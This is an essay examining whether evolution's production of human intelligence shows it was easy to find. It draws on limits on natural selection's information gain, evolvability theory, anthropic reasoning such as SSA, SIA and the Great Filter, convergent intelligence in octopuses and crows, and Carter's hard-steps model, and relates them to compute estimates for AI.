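Suppose each parent has two offspring and half of all offspring die before breeding, which keeps the population constant. If a genotype makes up a fraction p of the offspring and every copy survives, it makes up 2p of the survivors. Selection can therefore at most double a genotype's share in one generation. A genotype needs at least ten generations to go from one in 1,024 to the whole population, because 2^10 = 1,024. Picking out one possibility among 1,024 takes ten bits, so selection has supplied at most one bit per generation. If only one offspring in m survives, the limit is log2 m bits per generation. For a fish that lays a million eggs, the limit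 is about twenty bits, but selection supplies less than that because most of the young die for reasons unrelated to their genes.

Motoo Kimura in 1961 and Robert Worden in 1995 argued that there is a limit on how fast natural selection can accumulate genetic information. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applies this limit to mammals and concludes that an entire gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation.

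The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. Each has four possible values, or two bits, so the genome can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, about 750 megabytes. If our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees seven million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 280,000 generations since. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 35 kilobytes, or 0.005% of the genome's capacity. Nobody knows how many bits the difference between the species requires, though 35 kilobytes sounds like too little. Over the 600 million years since the first animals, at one generation a year, the same rate would give 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of the capacity.

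The derivation assumes that offspring inherit a genotype whole, but in sexual reproduction, recombination mixes the genes of two parents. The physicist David MacKay calculated how much difference this could make in a model where a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The fitter half of the offspring breed.

With mutation alone, the population gains about one bit per generation. Selection needs variation to act on, but in a genome where nine sites in ten are good, nine mutations in ten do damage. Creating more variation by mutating faster drags the average down. Recombination has no such cost. Children of two parents have on average the same number of good sites as their parents, but they vary around that average by an amount proportional to √G, for the same reason that the number of heads in G coin tosses does. Keeping the better half then raises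 the average by a similar amount. If a fraction f of the sites are good, MacKay's formula for the gain in good sites per generation is

0.62 × √(G f(1 − f)).

With 1,000 sites, half of them good, the gain is about ten good sites in one generation. All the sites are good after about 80 generations, while mutation alone takes about 1,000 even at the best possible rate.

The formula doesn't hold for the whole human genome. It predicts that selection would fill all 6 × 10^9 bits from a random start in about 200,000 generations, less time than has passed since the split from chimpanzees, which can't have happened. The formula fails when the population is much smaller than √G, which is about 77,000 here, and geneticists estimate that our ancestors' effective breeding population was around 10,000. It also assumes that each site contributes to fitness independently. When MacKay simulated a rule that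 rewarded particular pairs of sites, recombination slowed progress at first by splitting up the pairs, but the sexual population later overtook the asexual one.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a bound that does not require independent sites. It defines information by comparing what evolves under selection with what would evolve without it. If outcome u has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without, the information is the sum of ψ(u) log2(ψ(u)/φ(u)) over all outcomes. If four DNA letters would be equally likely without selection, selection that always produces the same one adds log2 4 = 2 bits. Selection that shifts the odds between two outcomes from 50:50 to 60:40 adds about 0.029 bits, so a thousand independent sites like that add about 29 bits.

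The gain per generation can't exceed kNC, where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures, in bits, how unequally the population reproduces. It is 1 if half the individuals have no offspring and the rest reproduce equally. This limit is about N times Kimura's. A population gets near it only if selection on each site is weak, because strong selection on a single variant yields as little as one bit per unit of C. According to Hledík and colleagues, this is why the earlier calculations gave such strict limits.

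For humans, Hledík and colleagues take N as 10,000 and C as 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation. Since the split from chimpanzees, that would come to 1.7 × 10^8 bits, about 3% of the genome's capacity and 600 times the old limit. They doubt that evolution achieved anything like it, because some selection was strong and changing conditions probably reversed some of the gains.

Selection also has to preserve its gains against mutation. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10^8, and early work suggested that selection could maintain only about 10^8 functional sites at that error rate. Recombination and weak selection also help here. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of forty individuals with 1,000 sites each maintained 88 bits of information indefinitely, with hardly any difference in fitness between individuals. Without recombination, populations maintained less information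 for the same variation in fitness.

These limits apply to biology too, which produced people anyway, so they are not an objection to evolving code in particular. They aren't very restrictive for a computer either. A one-megabyte program contains 8 × 10^6 bits. Suppose a thousand such programs copy themselves without recombination and gain one bit per generation. If copying takes one operation per bit, filling the megabyte would take about 6 × 10^16 operations, less than a billionth of the largest known training run. Running and testing the programs would take far more operations than copying them, but the speed limit itself would not stop the experiment.

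The benefit of recombination is less certain for code. An experimenter can easily make programs swap sections, but if each section depends on the others, the offspring of two working programs will usually not work. Hledík and colleagues note that recombination can also be a disadvantage in organisms when adaptation depends on particular combinations of genes. How much this hurts digital evolution depends on the programming language, as fragility does.

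The size of the genome is also some reason for optimism. The inherited instructions for a human being, brain included, fit into 750 megabytes, and Hledík and colleagues put the share under detectable selection below 15%, so the specification of a general learner may be fairly small. But a small specification can still be hard to find. The useful string at the start of this section has only 256 bits, and no feasible search would find it on the flat landscape.

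### Targets that selection can't reach in time

In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which abilities a population could evolve in a realistic number of generations. In his model, an organism is a rule that turns circumstances into responses, and its score is how often it matches an ideal rule, which gives the best response to each circumstance. In each generation, selection compares a limited number of mutants over a limited number of experiences and keeps one that does better, or at least no worse. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if a population can get close to any rule in it within polynomial time, meaning that the number of generations grows like n^2 or n^3, rather than 2^n, where n is the size of the problem.

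This makes evolution a form of learning. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), Artem Kaznatcheev describes Valiant's evolution as a subset of PAC learning, in which a learner must have a high probability of finding an approximately correct rule from examples. More exactly, it is equivalent to a restricted kind of statistical-query learning. A statistical-query learner can get averages over the examples, such as how often something is true, but never sees an individual example. Evolution has even less information, because the only averages available to it are the scores of the variants it has produced.

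Some rules are too hard for such a learner to find. Suppose an animal can sense 100 signals, each on or off at random, and should act whenever an odd number of the signals in some hidden group are on. A rule based on the wrong group gives the right response exactly half the time, even if that group differs from the right one by a single signal. Every mutant with the wrong group therefore scores the same, and there are about 10^30 possible groups. A learner that could record individual cases would need only slightly more than 100 of them to find the group with simple algebra.

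People can solve puzzles of this kind even though selection could not have built the answer into their genes. Selection only had to find an animal that learns. Valiant's negative results therefore limit which rules evolution can install directly, but we can infer little from them about what an evolved learner can do afterwards. Like the information limits, they apply to both cells and programs. They also assume a fixed ideal and concern the hardest rules in a class, which may not be the ones that matter for survival.

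Kaznatcheev proved a different kind of limit in 2019: on some landscapes, a population can't reach even a local peak in feasible time. A local peak is a point where no single mutation is an improvement, and biologists usually picture a population climbing to one and getting stuck there. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes interactions between genes as "transforming the mountain into a maze".

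Evolution can take a very long time to reach a fitness peak even without valleys or dead ends. A path that winds through the possible genomes, always uphill, could double in length with every two genes added. With 100 genes it would have 2^50 steps, or about 10^15, and a population that took one step a year would need about 80,000 times the age of the universe to finish it. Kaznatcheev showed that landscapes with a single peak can be this slow for a population that takes one beneficial mutation at a time, even though a short route to the top exists.

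On more rugged landscapes the result covers every evolutionary process, including those that sometimes move downhill. The 2013 paper had already stated a version for the NK model, in which each of N genes makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own state and the states of K others. When K is 2, every evolutionary process fails to reach a local peak in polynomial time on some of these landscapes, assuming that some problems in a class called PLS have no polynomial-time solution. In a PLS problem, the task is to find a candidate that no small change would improve, and each candidate is easy to check. Most theorists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

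A population that never reaches a peak always has improvements left to find, so this result does not prove that evolution makes no progress. Kaznatcheev presents the hardness as making open-ended evolution possible. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019), a project that built a simulator to test the idea, mentions Richard Lenski's long-running *E. coli* experiment in connection with open-ended evolution. Human intelligence did not have to be at a peak to evolve. The theorem concerns the worst landscapes of a given kind, and it is unknown how common they are in nature.

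This gives only limited reassurance to someone evolving programs, because fitness can rise forever through ever smaller refinements of the same ability. Some digital populations have stopped producing anything new. They may have run out of worthwhile improvements, in which case Kaznatcheev's maze-like fitness landscapes would not explain why they stopped.

### Free lunches

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems. The central theorem is that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible fitness landscape on a finite set of candidates, provided they never test the same candidate twice. People sometimes cite these theorems as proof that evolution cannot work without help.

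To see why, take four programs, each of which passes or fails a test, so that there are 16 possible landscapes. A search that can test two programs will find a passing one in 12 of the 16 landscapes, however it chooses the two. The first result doesn't help predict the others, because each untested program passes in exactly half of the landscapes that fit that result. The same reasoning applies with more programs, so a method that moves towards the worst candidates does as well, on average across all landscapes, as one that moves towards the best.

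So variation and selection have no advantage that holds on every landscape, and any success they have depends on structure in the one they face. But almost all the landscapes the theorem averages over are patternless, with neighbouring programs no more alike in score than distant ones. Lewontin's enzymes show that biological landscapes do have structure. The theorem applies equally to engineering and every other search method, so it gives no reason to expect evolution to do worse than engineers.

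No theorem yet lets an experimenter check in advance whether a new programming language has enough structure for selection to exploit. Even in biology, the theory of what selection can find is incomplete. In *Adaptive ratchets and the evolution of molecular complexity*, Röschinger, Morán-Tovar and colleagues (2021) write that we do not understand in general how evolution generates increasing complexity. Their own explanation covers only short stretches of DNA and protein that bind to a target.

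## Why our own existence is weak evidence

Neither the size of evolution's search nor the theory of selection settles how hard it was to find human-level intelligence. Evolution's success in its one long run on Earth is only weak evidence that it was easy.

When a trait has evolved on Earth, it is usually fair to infer that evolution is likely to produce it. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins evolved. Suppose one theory predicts that 1% of planets with life have sonar, and another predicts 90%. We are 90 times as likely to find sonar on Earth if the second theory is right, so finding it should multiply the odds of the second theory relative to the first by 90.

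The inference fails for intelligence because a planet where intelligence never evolved has nobody to observe that it didn't. Observers can only look out from places that produced observers, and the resulting bias is called an observation selection effect. The physicist Carter (1983) held that researchers should allow for "our own limitations as living organisms", just as they already allow for what their instruments can't detect.

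Shulman and Bostrom describe an easy scenario, in which intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and a hard one, in which it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Every civilisation in either scenario will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so we can't tell from evolution's success on Earth which scenario is real.

This reasoning works only if the universe is very large. If one planet in 10^1000 produces a civilisation and there are 10^25 planets, the chance that any civilisation exists is one in 10^975. Our existence would then be overwhelming evidence against the hard scenario. Bostrom and Ćirković use the same logic in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, with a toy example from quantum physics where a theory gives a probability of 10^-30 to the only outcome that contains observers. If just one outcome is real, our existence counts strongly against the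 theory. But they report that cosmologists agree the universe is enormous, and that a majority probably think it is infinite. In an infinite universe, there are civilisations in both scenarios.

### A coin toss and two rules

Philosophers disagree about what you should infer from being one of the observers. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading rules with an example they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. You know all this, you can't see into the other rooms, and you discover that you are in one of the first ten. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

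Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the set of actual observers like you. This set is called the reference class, and here it is everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only ten people in a thousand are. You are 100 times as likely to be in one of those rooms on heads as on tails, so learning that you are in one raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

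The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds a second step, in which you favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist, other things equal. You multiply each hypothesis's ordinary probability by the number of observers whose situation you can't distinguish from your own, then rescale so the probabilities add up to one. Before you learn your room number, there are ten such observers if the coin landed heads and a thousand if it landed tails, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Once you know you are in one of the first ten rooms, there are ten such observers either way, and the odds are even.

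The same rules give enormously different answers when applied to the evolution of intelligence. Suppose you start by thinking the two scenarios equally likely. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved in either scenario. The odds therefore stay even, and you have to look for other evidence, such as how long the major steps took and which abilities evolved more than once.

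Under SIA, the easy scenario becomes about 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one, because it contains about that many times as many observers like us. Hardly any evidence could reverse this. If all our other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be 10^976 to one in favour of the easy one. Shulman and Bostrom say that someone who follows SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

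### What each rule costs

Anyone who accepts SIA can accept premise (2), that intelligence was not hard to evolve, with almost no further argument. The main objection to SIA is that it yields a confident conclusion about biology from hardly any biological evidence.

Bostrom and Ćirković illustrate the complaint with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, which fit the evidence equally well and agree about the size of the universe, but observers are a trillion times as densely spread under the second. The physicists are about to run an easy experiment to decide between them when a philosopher who follows SIA tells them not to bother, because the first theory has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. They run it anyway, and the result favours the first theory, with a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading. Under SIA, the philosopher should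 still give the first theory a probability of about one in a million and bet against it.

They devised this version to answer Ken Olum, a defender of SIA who had suggested that very large universes might deserve a low prior probability. His suggestion doesn't help when both theories describe a universe of the same size. The story is also uncomfortably close to the question about evolution, because the easy and hard scenarios can involve universes of the same size and differ only in how densely observers are spread through them.

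Infinite worlds create a further problem for SIA. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. But in an infinite universe, both scenarios contain infinitely many such observers, so multiplying by their number no longer favours either. To recover the factor of 10^1000, a defender of SIA also needs a rule for measuring how common observers are.

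The best argument for accepting SIA despite its strange consequences is that SSA has strange consequences too. About 70 billion people have been born so far. If there will only ever be 200 billion, a randomly chosen person is a thousand times as likely to have your place in the birth order as if there will be 200 trillion. SSA therefore raises the odds of the smaller total, and so of early extinction, by a factor of a thousand. This is the doomsday argument, and SIA cancels it exactly because it favours the larger total by the same factor. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that any view other than SIA must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. For example, suppose we change the coin toss so that God fills the first ten rooms and only then tosses the coin to decide whether to fill the rest. Under SSA, the first ten people should be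 99% confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads.

Bostrom and Ćirković reject both SIA and the doomsday argument. Their preferred theory lets the reference class change with time and with what the observer knows, so the doomsday argument depends on assumptions that people are free to reject. But this gives people even more freedom in choosing a reference class, and that freedom was already the weakest part of SSA. They concede that the choice is "far from innocent". In God's Coin Toss, if the class contains only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at one half.

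The choice of reference class matters just as much for evolution. Suppose the class includes every animal that has experiences. In the hard scenario, nearly all of these animals live on planets without a civilisation, so a random one would be extremely unlikely to find itself in a civilisation. In the easy scenario, this would be far less surprising. If animals are about equally common in both scenarios, SSA favours the easy one by a factor of roughly 10^1000, just as SIA does. SSA is neutral only if the reference class excludes animals such as octopuses and crows, and SSA doesn't specify whether it should.

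Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, tries to do without a reference class by using all your evidence except which observer you are. You then know that somebody exists with exactly your memories and perceptions. In a finite universe where such a person is very unlikely to appear at all, more civilisations make one more likely, so the result is close to SIA's. In an infinite universe where everything possible happens somewhere, such a person exists in both scenarios, so the evidence is neutral again.

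The dispute is unresolved, so premise (2) shouldn't depend on its outcome. Someone undecided between the rules can reasonably lean towards the easy scenario, since SIA and some versions of SSA heavily favour it and the other versions of SSA are neutral. But that lean rests on a theory of how to reason, so it is only as well supported as the theory.

### Empty skies and simulated observers

Even someone who fully accepts SIA should not conclude that intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life. SIA favours hypotheses on which many observers see what we see, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence were common and civilisations spread between the stars, one of them might have settled the Earth before humans evolved, and nobody here would see an apparently empty galaxy. Something must have prevented that settlement, and the economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter"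 for the combined barriers between lifeless matter and visible, expanding civilisations.

Shulman and Bostrom explain that SIA favours putting the filter after the evolution of intelligence. Suppose you give 99.9% probability to the idea that the galaxy looks empty because intelligence is rare, and 0.1% to the idea that intelligence is common but interstellar travel is impossible. If the second idea implies a million times as many civilisations that see an empty galaxy, SIA makes it about a thousand times as likely as the first. The same reasoning also favours the idea that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves before they spread.

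SIA can also count against AI. Shulman and Bostrom cite Katja Grace's point that advanced AI should be good at overcoming obstacles to interstellar travel. If SIA gives us reason to think that nobody overcomes them, it should also give us reason to doubt that such powerful AI is possible. Shulman and Bostrom think the simulation argument arguably makes this worry moot.

The simulation argument assumes that a computer simulation of a brain could be conscious. If so, advanced civilisations could create far more simulated people with experiences like ours than ever evolved. The argument's assumptions may be false, so on its own it doesn't show that we are simulated. But under SIA, even a small probability that they are true is multiplied by the vast number of simulated observers, which makes it nearly certain that we are simulated. The empty galaxy we see would then be part of the simulation,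 and so poor evidence about how common civilisations are outside it.

Under that hypothesis, the number of observers like us depends mainly on how much computing material civilisations control. Once there are enough civilisations to claim most of it, making intelligence easier to evolve adds almost no observers, and SIA stops favouring it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA, intelligence could still evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system. How many depends on how far civilisations spread. If one civilisation could fill a galaxy of 10^11 stars, SIA would barely favour one success per star over one per 10^11 stars. So SIA can rule out a success rate of one in 10^1000 and still allow one too low for rerunning evolution to be practical.

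### The price of a lucky planet

If one planet in N produces human-level intelligence, a success takes on average N times as much computation as a single run, so the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP has to be multiplied by N. But simulating N planets independently gives only about a 63% chance of at least one success, and simulating 3N planets raises it to 95%.

Ege Erdil raised this problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. Observers can't infer N from their own success, so Erdil worried that the correction might make the whole estimate worthless. The AI researcher John Schulman replied that running N separate searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search N times as long.

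Suppose, for example, that intelligence takes two steps in sequence, and each takes on average 100 times as long as a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes both in time is about one in 20,000, so a programmer who simulated planets with realistic lifetimes would need about 20,000 runs for each success. But the programmer could also keep one simulated planet habitable until it completed both steps. That would take about 200 habitable lifetimes on average, a hundredth of the computation, because progress on the first step is kept until the second is complete, whereas most of the short runs end before completing either.

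Erdil used this idea to estimate the correction. A hard step is an evolutionary change whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to T^n, as long as that chance is small, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^n. If the chance on an ordinary planet is one in 10^20, raising it to roughly even odds takes about 10^(20/n) times as long.

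The figure of 10^20 comes from a model by Hanson and colleagues of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand very fast and visibly change the regions they control. In that model such civilisations originate about a billion light-years apart, and Erdil put the number of planets in a cube of that size at about 10^20. The correction depends heavily on the number of hard steps:

| Hard steps | Extra running time | Evolution anchor after correction |
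|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 FLOP |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 FLOP |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 times | 5 × 10^47 FLOP |
| 6 | 2,000 times | 2 × 10^44 FLOP |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 FLOP |
| 12 | 50 times | 5 × 10^42 FLOP |

The approximation leaves out a factor smaller than three, which hardly matters here. Erdil took Hanson's best guess to be about ten steps, in which case luck adds only two orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's estimate as about six steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. They report Erdil's conclusion as a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which raises the anchor to at most 10^47 FLOP, but three steps would add nearly seven orders of magnitude. According to a letter in Inference, the range in the wider literature is roughly two to ten steps. Two steps would add ten orders of magnitude.

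The 10^20 figure is less certain than the number of steps. We can't estimate it from the timing of events on Earth, because on the rare planets that succeed, a step that normally takes a hundred billion years would take about as long as one that normally takes ten billion. Erdil therefore had to rely on a model of alien civilizations, which nobody has observed. That model also assumes one side of the dispute about observers. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA, while other researchers have applied SIA or a decision-theoretic approach to the same question.

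The saving from one long run also disappears if evolution can get permanently stuck. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which the first kind of nervous system to evolve takes over the available ecological niches, and most kinds can't develop into anything like a human brain. Waiting longer on a planet with the wrong kind doesn't help, so the programmer has to start again. If one start in N produces a suitable nervous system, the full factor of N applies again to that part of the run.

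A commenter on Erdil's question wondered whether evolution was as likely to have been unlucky as lucky, and suggested a 10% chance that the anchor should be ten times higher and a 10% chance that it should be ten times lower. Those odds raise the anchor's expected value by about 80%, because a tenfold increase adds far more than a tenfold reduction removes. Erdil doubted that good and bad luck were equally likely. If the whole Great Filter is behind us, evolution on Earth must have been very lucky at some point.

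Evolution's luck matters to a programmer only if it occurred in steps the programmer has to repeat. Suppose that one planet in 10^17 evolves animals with neurons, and one in a thousand of those goes on to evolve human-level intelligence. The overall rate is one in 10^20, but a programmer who can start with simulated neurons faces odds of one in a thousand. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's argument that no correction for luck is needed if everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, because a hard step is unlikely in so short a period under Hanson's model. If the rare step was instead an early feature of neurons that all later brains inherited, the programmer might unknowingly leave it out, and no amount of extra running time would make up for the omission.

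## What the history of life on Earth adds

Observation selection effects can hide how much luck our own ancestry involved. But they are no reason to expect similar abilities in distantly related animals, and we can calculate how they distort the dates of the major steps. Other animals and those dates are therefore the main biological evidence on premise (2), that human intelligence was not hard to evolve.

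### Minds that evolved separately

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. Shulman and Bostrom point to three groups of animals that evolved complex learning, memory and tool use separately from us:

| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
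| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools from sticks and leaves, passing on patterns of tool use, deceiving others to protect hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, empathy, passing the mirror test |

Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The octopus is the case most distantly related to us. Our last shared ancestor was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and nematodes and earthworms also descend from it. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and it is organised very differently from ours. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) describes an extra eightfold cluster of neurons that controls the arms autonomously.

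If we reason by SSA about evolved intelligent beings, we should expect to find these abilities once, in our own ancestry, whether they were easy or hard to evolve. But we are more likely to find a second case if they were easy. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance of at least one more success within a time τ as 1 − e^(−τ/β), where β is the average waiting time. Suppose complex learning takes 560 million years on average to evolve from a wormlike ancestor. The chance of a second case in the 560 million years available is then 63%. If the average is a thousand times longer, the chance is 0.1%. Finding clever octopuses should therefore multiply the odds of the shorter average over the longer one by about 630.

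The calculation works only if the second lineage evolved the ability independently. The essay *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* rejects the great apes as evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Chimpanzees and humans inherited most features of their brains from the same fairly recent ancestor, so any luck in that ancestor's history counts only once.

### Two ways to build a pallium

The same doubt could apply to crows, because birds and mammals both inherited a pallium, the part of the brain most involved in cognition. In mammals it includes the neocortex, where neurons lie in layers. Birds have clumps of neurons without layers, and anatomists a century ago took this to mean that much of bird behaviour was reflex. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), that view began to change in the 1960s, when Harvey Karten found similar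 circuits in the brains of mammals and birds. But both groups might have inherited those circuits from a common ancestor.

Two studies published in 2025 suggest that birds and mammals separately evolved the circuits they use for cognitive tasks. Fernando García-Moreno, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and their collaborators examined how the pallium develops. *Rethinking brain evolution* reports that the neurons that perform these tasks form in different places and at different times in bird and mammal embryos, which would be unexpected if both groups had inherited the circuits from a common ancestor. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) catalogued the cell types of the bird brain by the genes each one uses and compared them with those of mammals and reptiles. Birds have kept most of the inhibitory neurons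 (which quieten other neurons) that vertebrates have had for hundreds of millions of years. Their excitatory neurons, which pass information on, have mostly evolved in their own way, though SciTechDaily mentions a few types that resemble those in the mammalian claustrum and hippocampus.

Bird and mammal brains did not evolve completely independently. *Mammals and birds took different paths* (2025) lists a third paper whose title reports similarities between the cell types of the two groups. Birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, but from some shared parts. This makes it less likely that the circuits were a fluke, though the shared parts could still have been one.

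### What a second case leaves open

Shulman considered three explanations of why octopuses, crows and elephants are clever. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once animals have nervous systems. Alternatively, the ancestor these animals share with us may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, which we observe only because we could not have evolved without it. Or there may be a hard step between clever animals and people.

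The history of eyes makes the lucky ancestor more plausible. Eyes have evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some common regulatory genes, such as PAX6, which the animals' last common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure mechanism in the ancestor of octopuses and humans could have been equally important for intelligence, and extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. They say the nervous system itself evolved only once. Intelligence in many descendants would not show that such a mechanism was easy to evolve, because they would all have inherited it from the same ancestor.

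An animal may also be clever in a way that could not lead to general intelligence. Chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody can extend their algorithms into general intelligence, and the same might be true of the algorithms an octopus's brain uses. If crows and mammals evolved similar circuits, they may well have evolved similar computations, so crow intelligence is probably better evidence about our own than octopus intelligence is. This is an inference from anatomy, however, since neither bird study identified an algorithm.

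People disagree most about the step from animal to human intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that only one of about 50 billion species has evolved human intelligence, so the chance of it evolving must be low. Carl Sagan replied that intelligence could evolve by many paths, so it might be likely overall even if each path is very unlikely. Mayr's count also treats every species as a separate, uninterrupted attempt. But humans have driven other species extinct, including, according to Shulman and Bostrom, all other hominids, and have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents a second, most civilisations will find no equals on their planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

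Language is the best candidate for a hard step in that gap. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the view that human thought depends on "merge", an operation that combines two items into a set and can be repeated to build nested expressions. If merge needed a particular combination of genes that were useless separately, selection could not have assembled it gradually. Other researchers think language evolved by small improvements, as eyes did. A comparative survey by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. That favours the gradual view but doesn't settle the matter, because even a small addition to existing abilities can be very unlikely.

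### Carter's coincidence

The timing of evolution can give some evidence about steps that happened only once. In 1983 Brandon Carter, who drew attention to observation selection effects, noticed that people appeared when the Earth was almost five billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion. The Sun's life depends on how fast it burns hydrogen, and the pace of evolution depends on biology, so there is no obvious reason for the time people took to appear to be so close to the Sun's lifetime.

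Carter considered three possibilities for the average time that intelligence takes to evolve on a planet like ours. If it were much shorter than the life of the star, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it were about the same, that would be a coincidence, since the two processes are unrelated. If it were much longer, most planets would never produce intelligence. The few that did would have to do so before their star failed, and would probably do so fairly late. Carter chose the last option, which implies that civilisations are rare.

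The argument works only if we start by assuming that the average time intelligence takes to evolve could be almost anything, from far below a billion years to far above ten billion. It also requires that nothing else delayed our evolution, which geologists dispute.

Carter turned the argument into a model by dividing our history into easy and hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) illustrates the difference with dice. Getting two sixes in a row is an easy step with hundreds of throws, but a hard step with only a dozen.

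### Why hard steps all take about the same time

One might hope to tell which steps were hardest from how long they took. Robin Hanson showed why this fails by imagining someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. About one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, and we hear only about those. LessWrong's *Great Filter* quotes the average times in the successful attempts:

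| Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.24 |

The average time left at the end is also 0.24 hours. The easiest lock takes about its usual time, but the two hardest take about the same time as each other, although one is ten times harder. Making the last lock a million times harder still would make successful attempts rarer, but would hardly change the time that lock takes in them.

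The mathematics behind this is short. Suppose that once the previous step is complete, step i has a constant chance λi of happening each year. For a hard step, the chance that it happens within t years is approximately λi t, because that product is small for any t the planet has. Now take two steps that must happen in order. If the first happens at time s, the second has t − s years left, so its chance is about λ2(t − s). Adding up the possibilities for every s between 0 and t gives λ1λ2t²/2. Each further step contributes another rate and another power of t, so the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is approximately

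λ1λ2…λn × t^n / n!

The rates of the steps determine how rare success is, but they cancel when we compare successful planets with one another. If planets stay habitable for a time T and success requires n steps, the fraction of successful planets that have finished by time t is (t/T)^n. On average, successful planets finish n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, and each step and the time left over last T/(n + 1).

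Cancer researchers use the same mathematics. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each usually takes far longer than a lifetime to appear in any one cell. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the timing of cancers follows the predicted power law. So the formula describes at least one real process in which rare steps accumulate, but this doesn't show that intelligence evolved that way.

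### How many hard steps the Earth's dates allow

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and a common estimate is that it will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If evolving intelligence takes seven hard steps, each of which would typically need more time than the planet has, then the fraction of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth did is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 22%. Hanson's 1998 simulation gave 21%. The fraction is 80% for one step, 7% for twelve, 1% for twenty and about 3 × 10^-10 for a hundred, so we can reject any theory on which our ancestors were lucky at hundreds of such steps.

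The number of steps is uncertain below that. Given that humans appeared about 80% of the way through the window, four or five steps fit best, but one or twelve still fit about half as well. Hanson and colleagues got about four steps by dividing a window of 5.4 billion years by the 1.1 billion that remain, and about twelve by dividing it by the 0.4 billion that life took to appear. They cautiously compromised on an estimate of six.

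The inferred number of hard steps also depends on how long Earth's climate is forecast to stay habitable. When Carter thought that five billion years remained, he inferred one or two hard steps. After researchers cut the estimate to about one billion, he preferred five or six. In Overcoming Bias' *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, Hanson considered a study estimating that 1.75 to 3.25 billion years remained, and went back to one or two. At the top of that range, only 2% of planets with seven hard steps would complete them as early as we did.

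None of these calculations limits how hard any single step was. A step with a chance of 10^-1000 fits the dates as well as one with a chance of one in a hundred. The timing evidence therefore rules out a long series of improbable steps, but not a single extremely improbable one.

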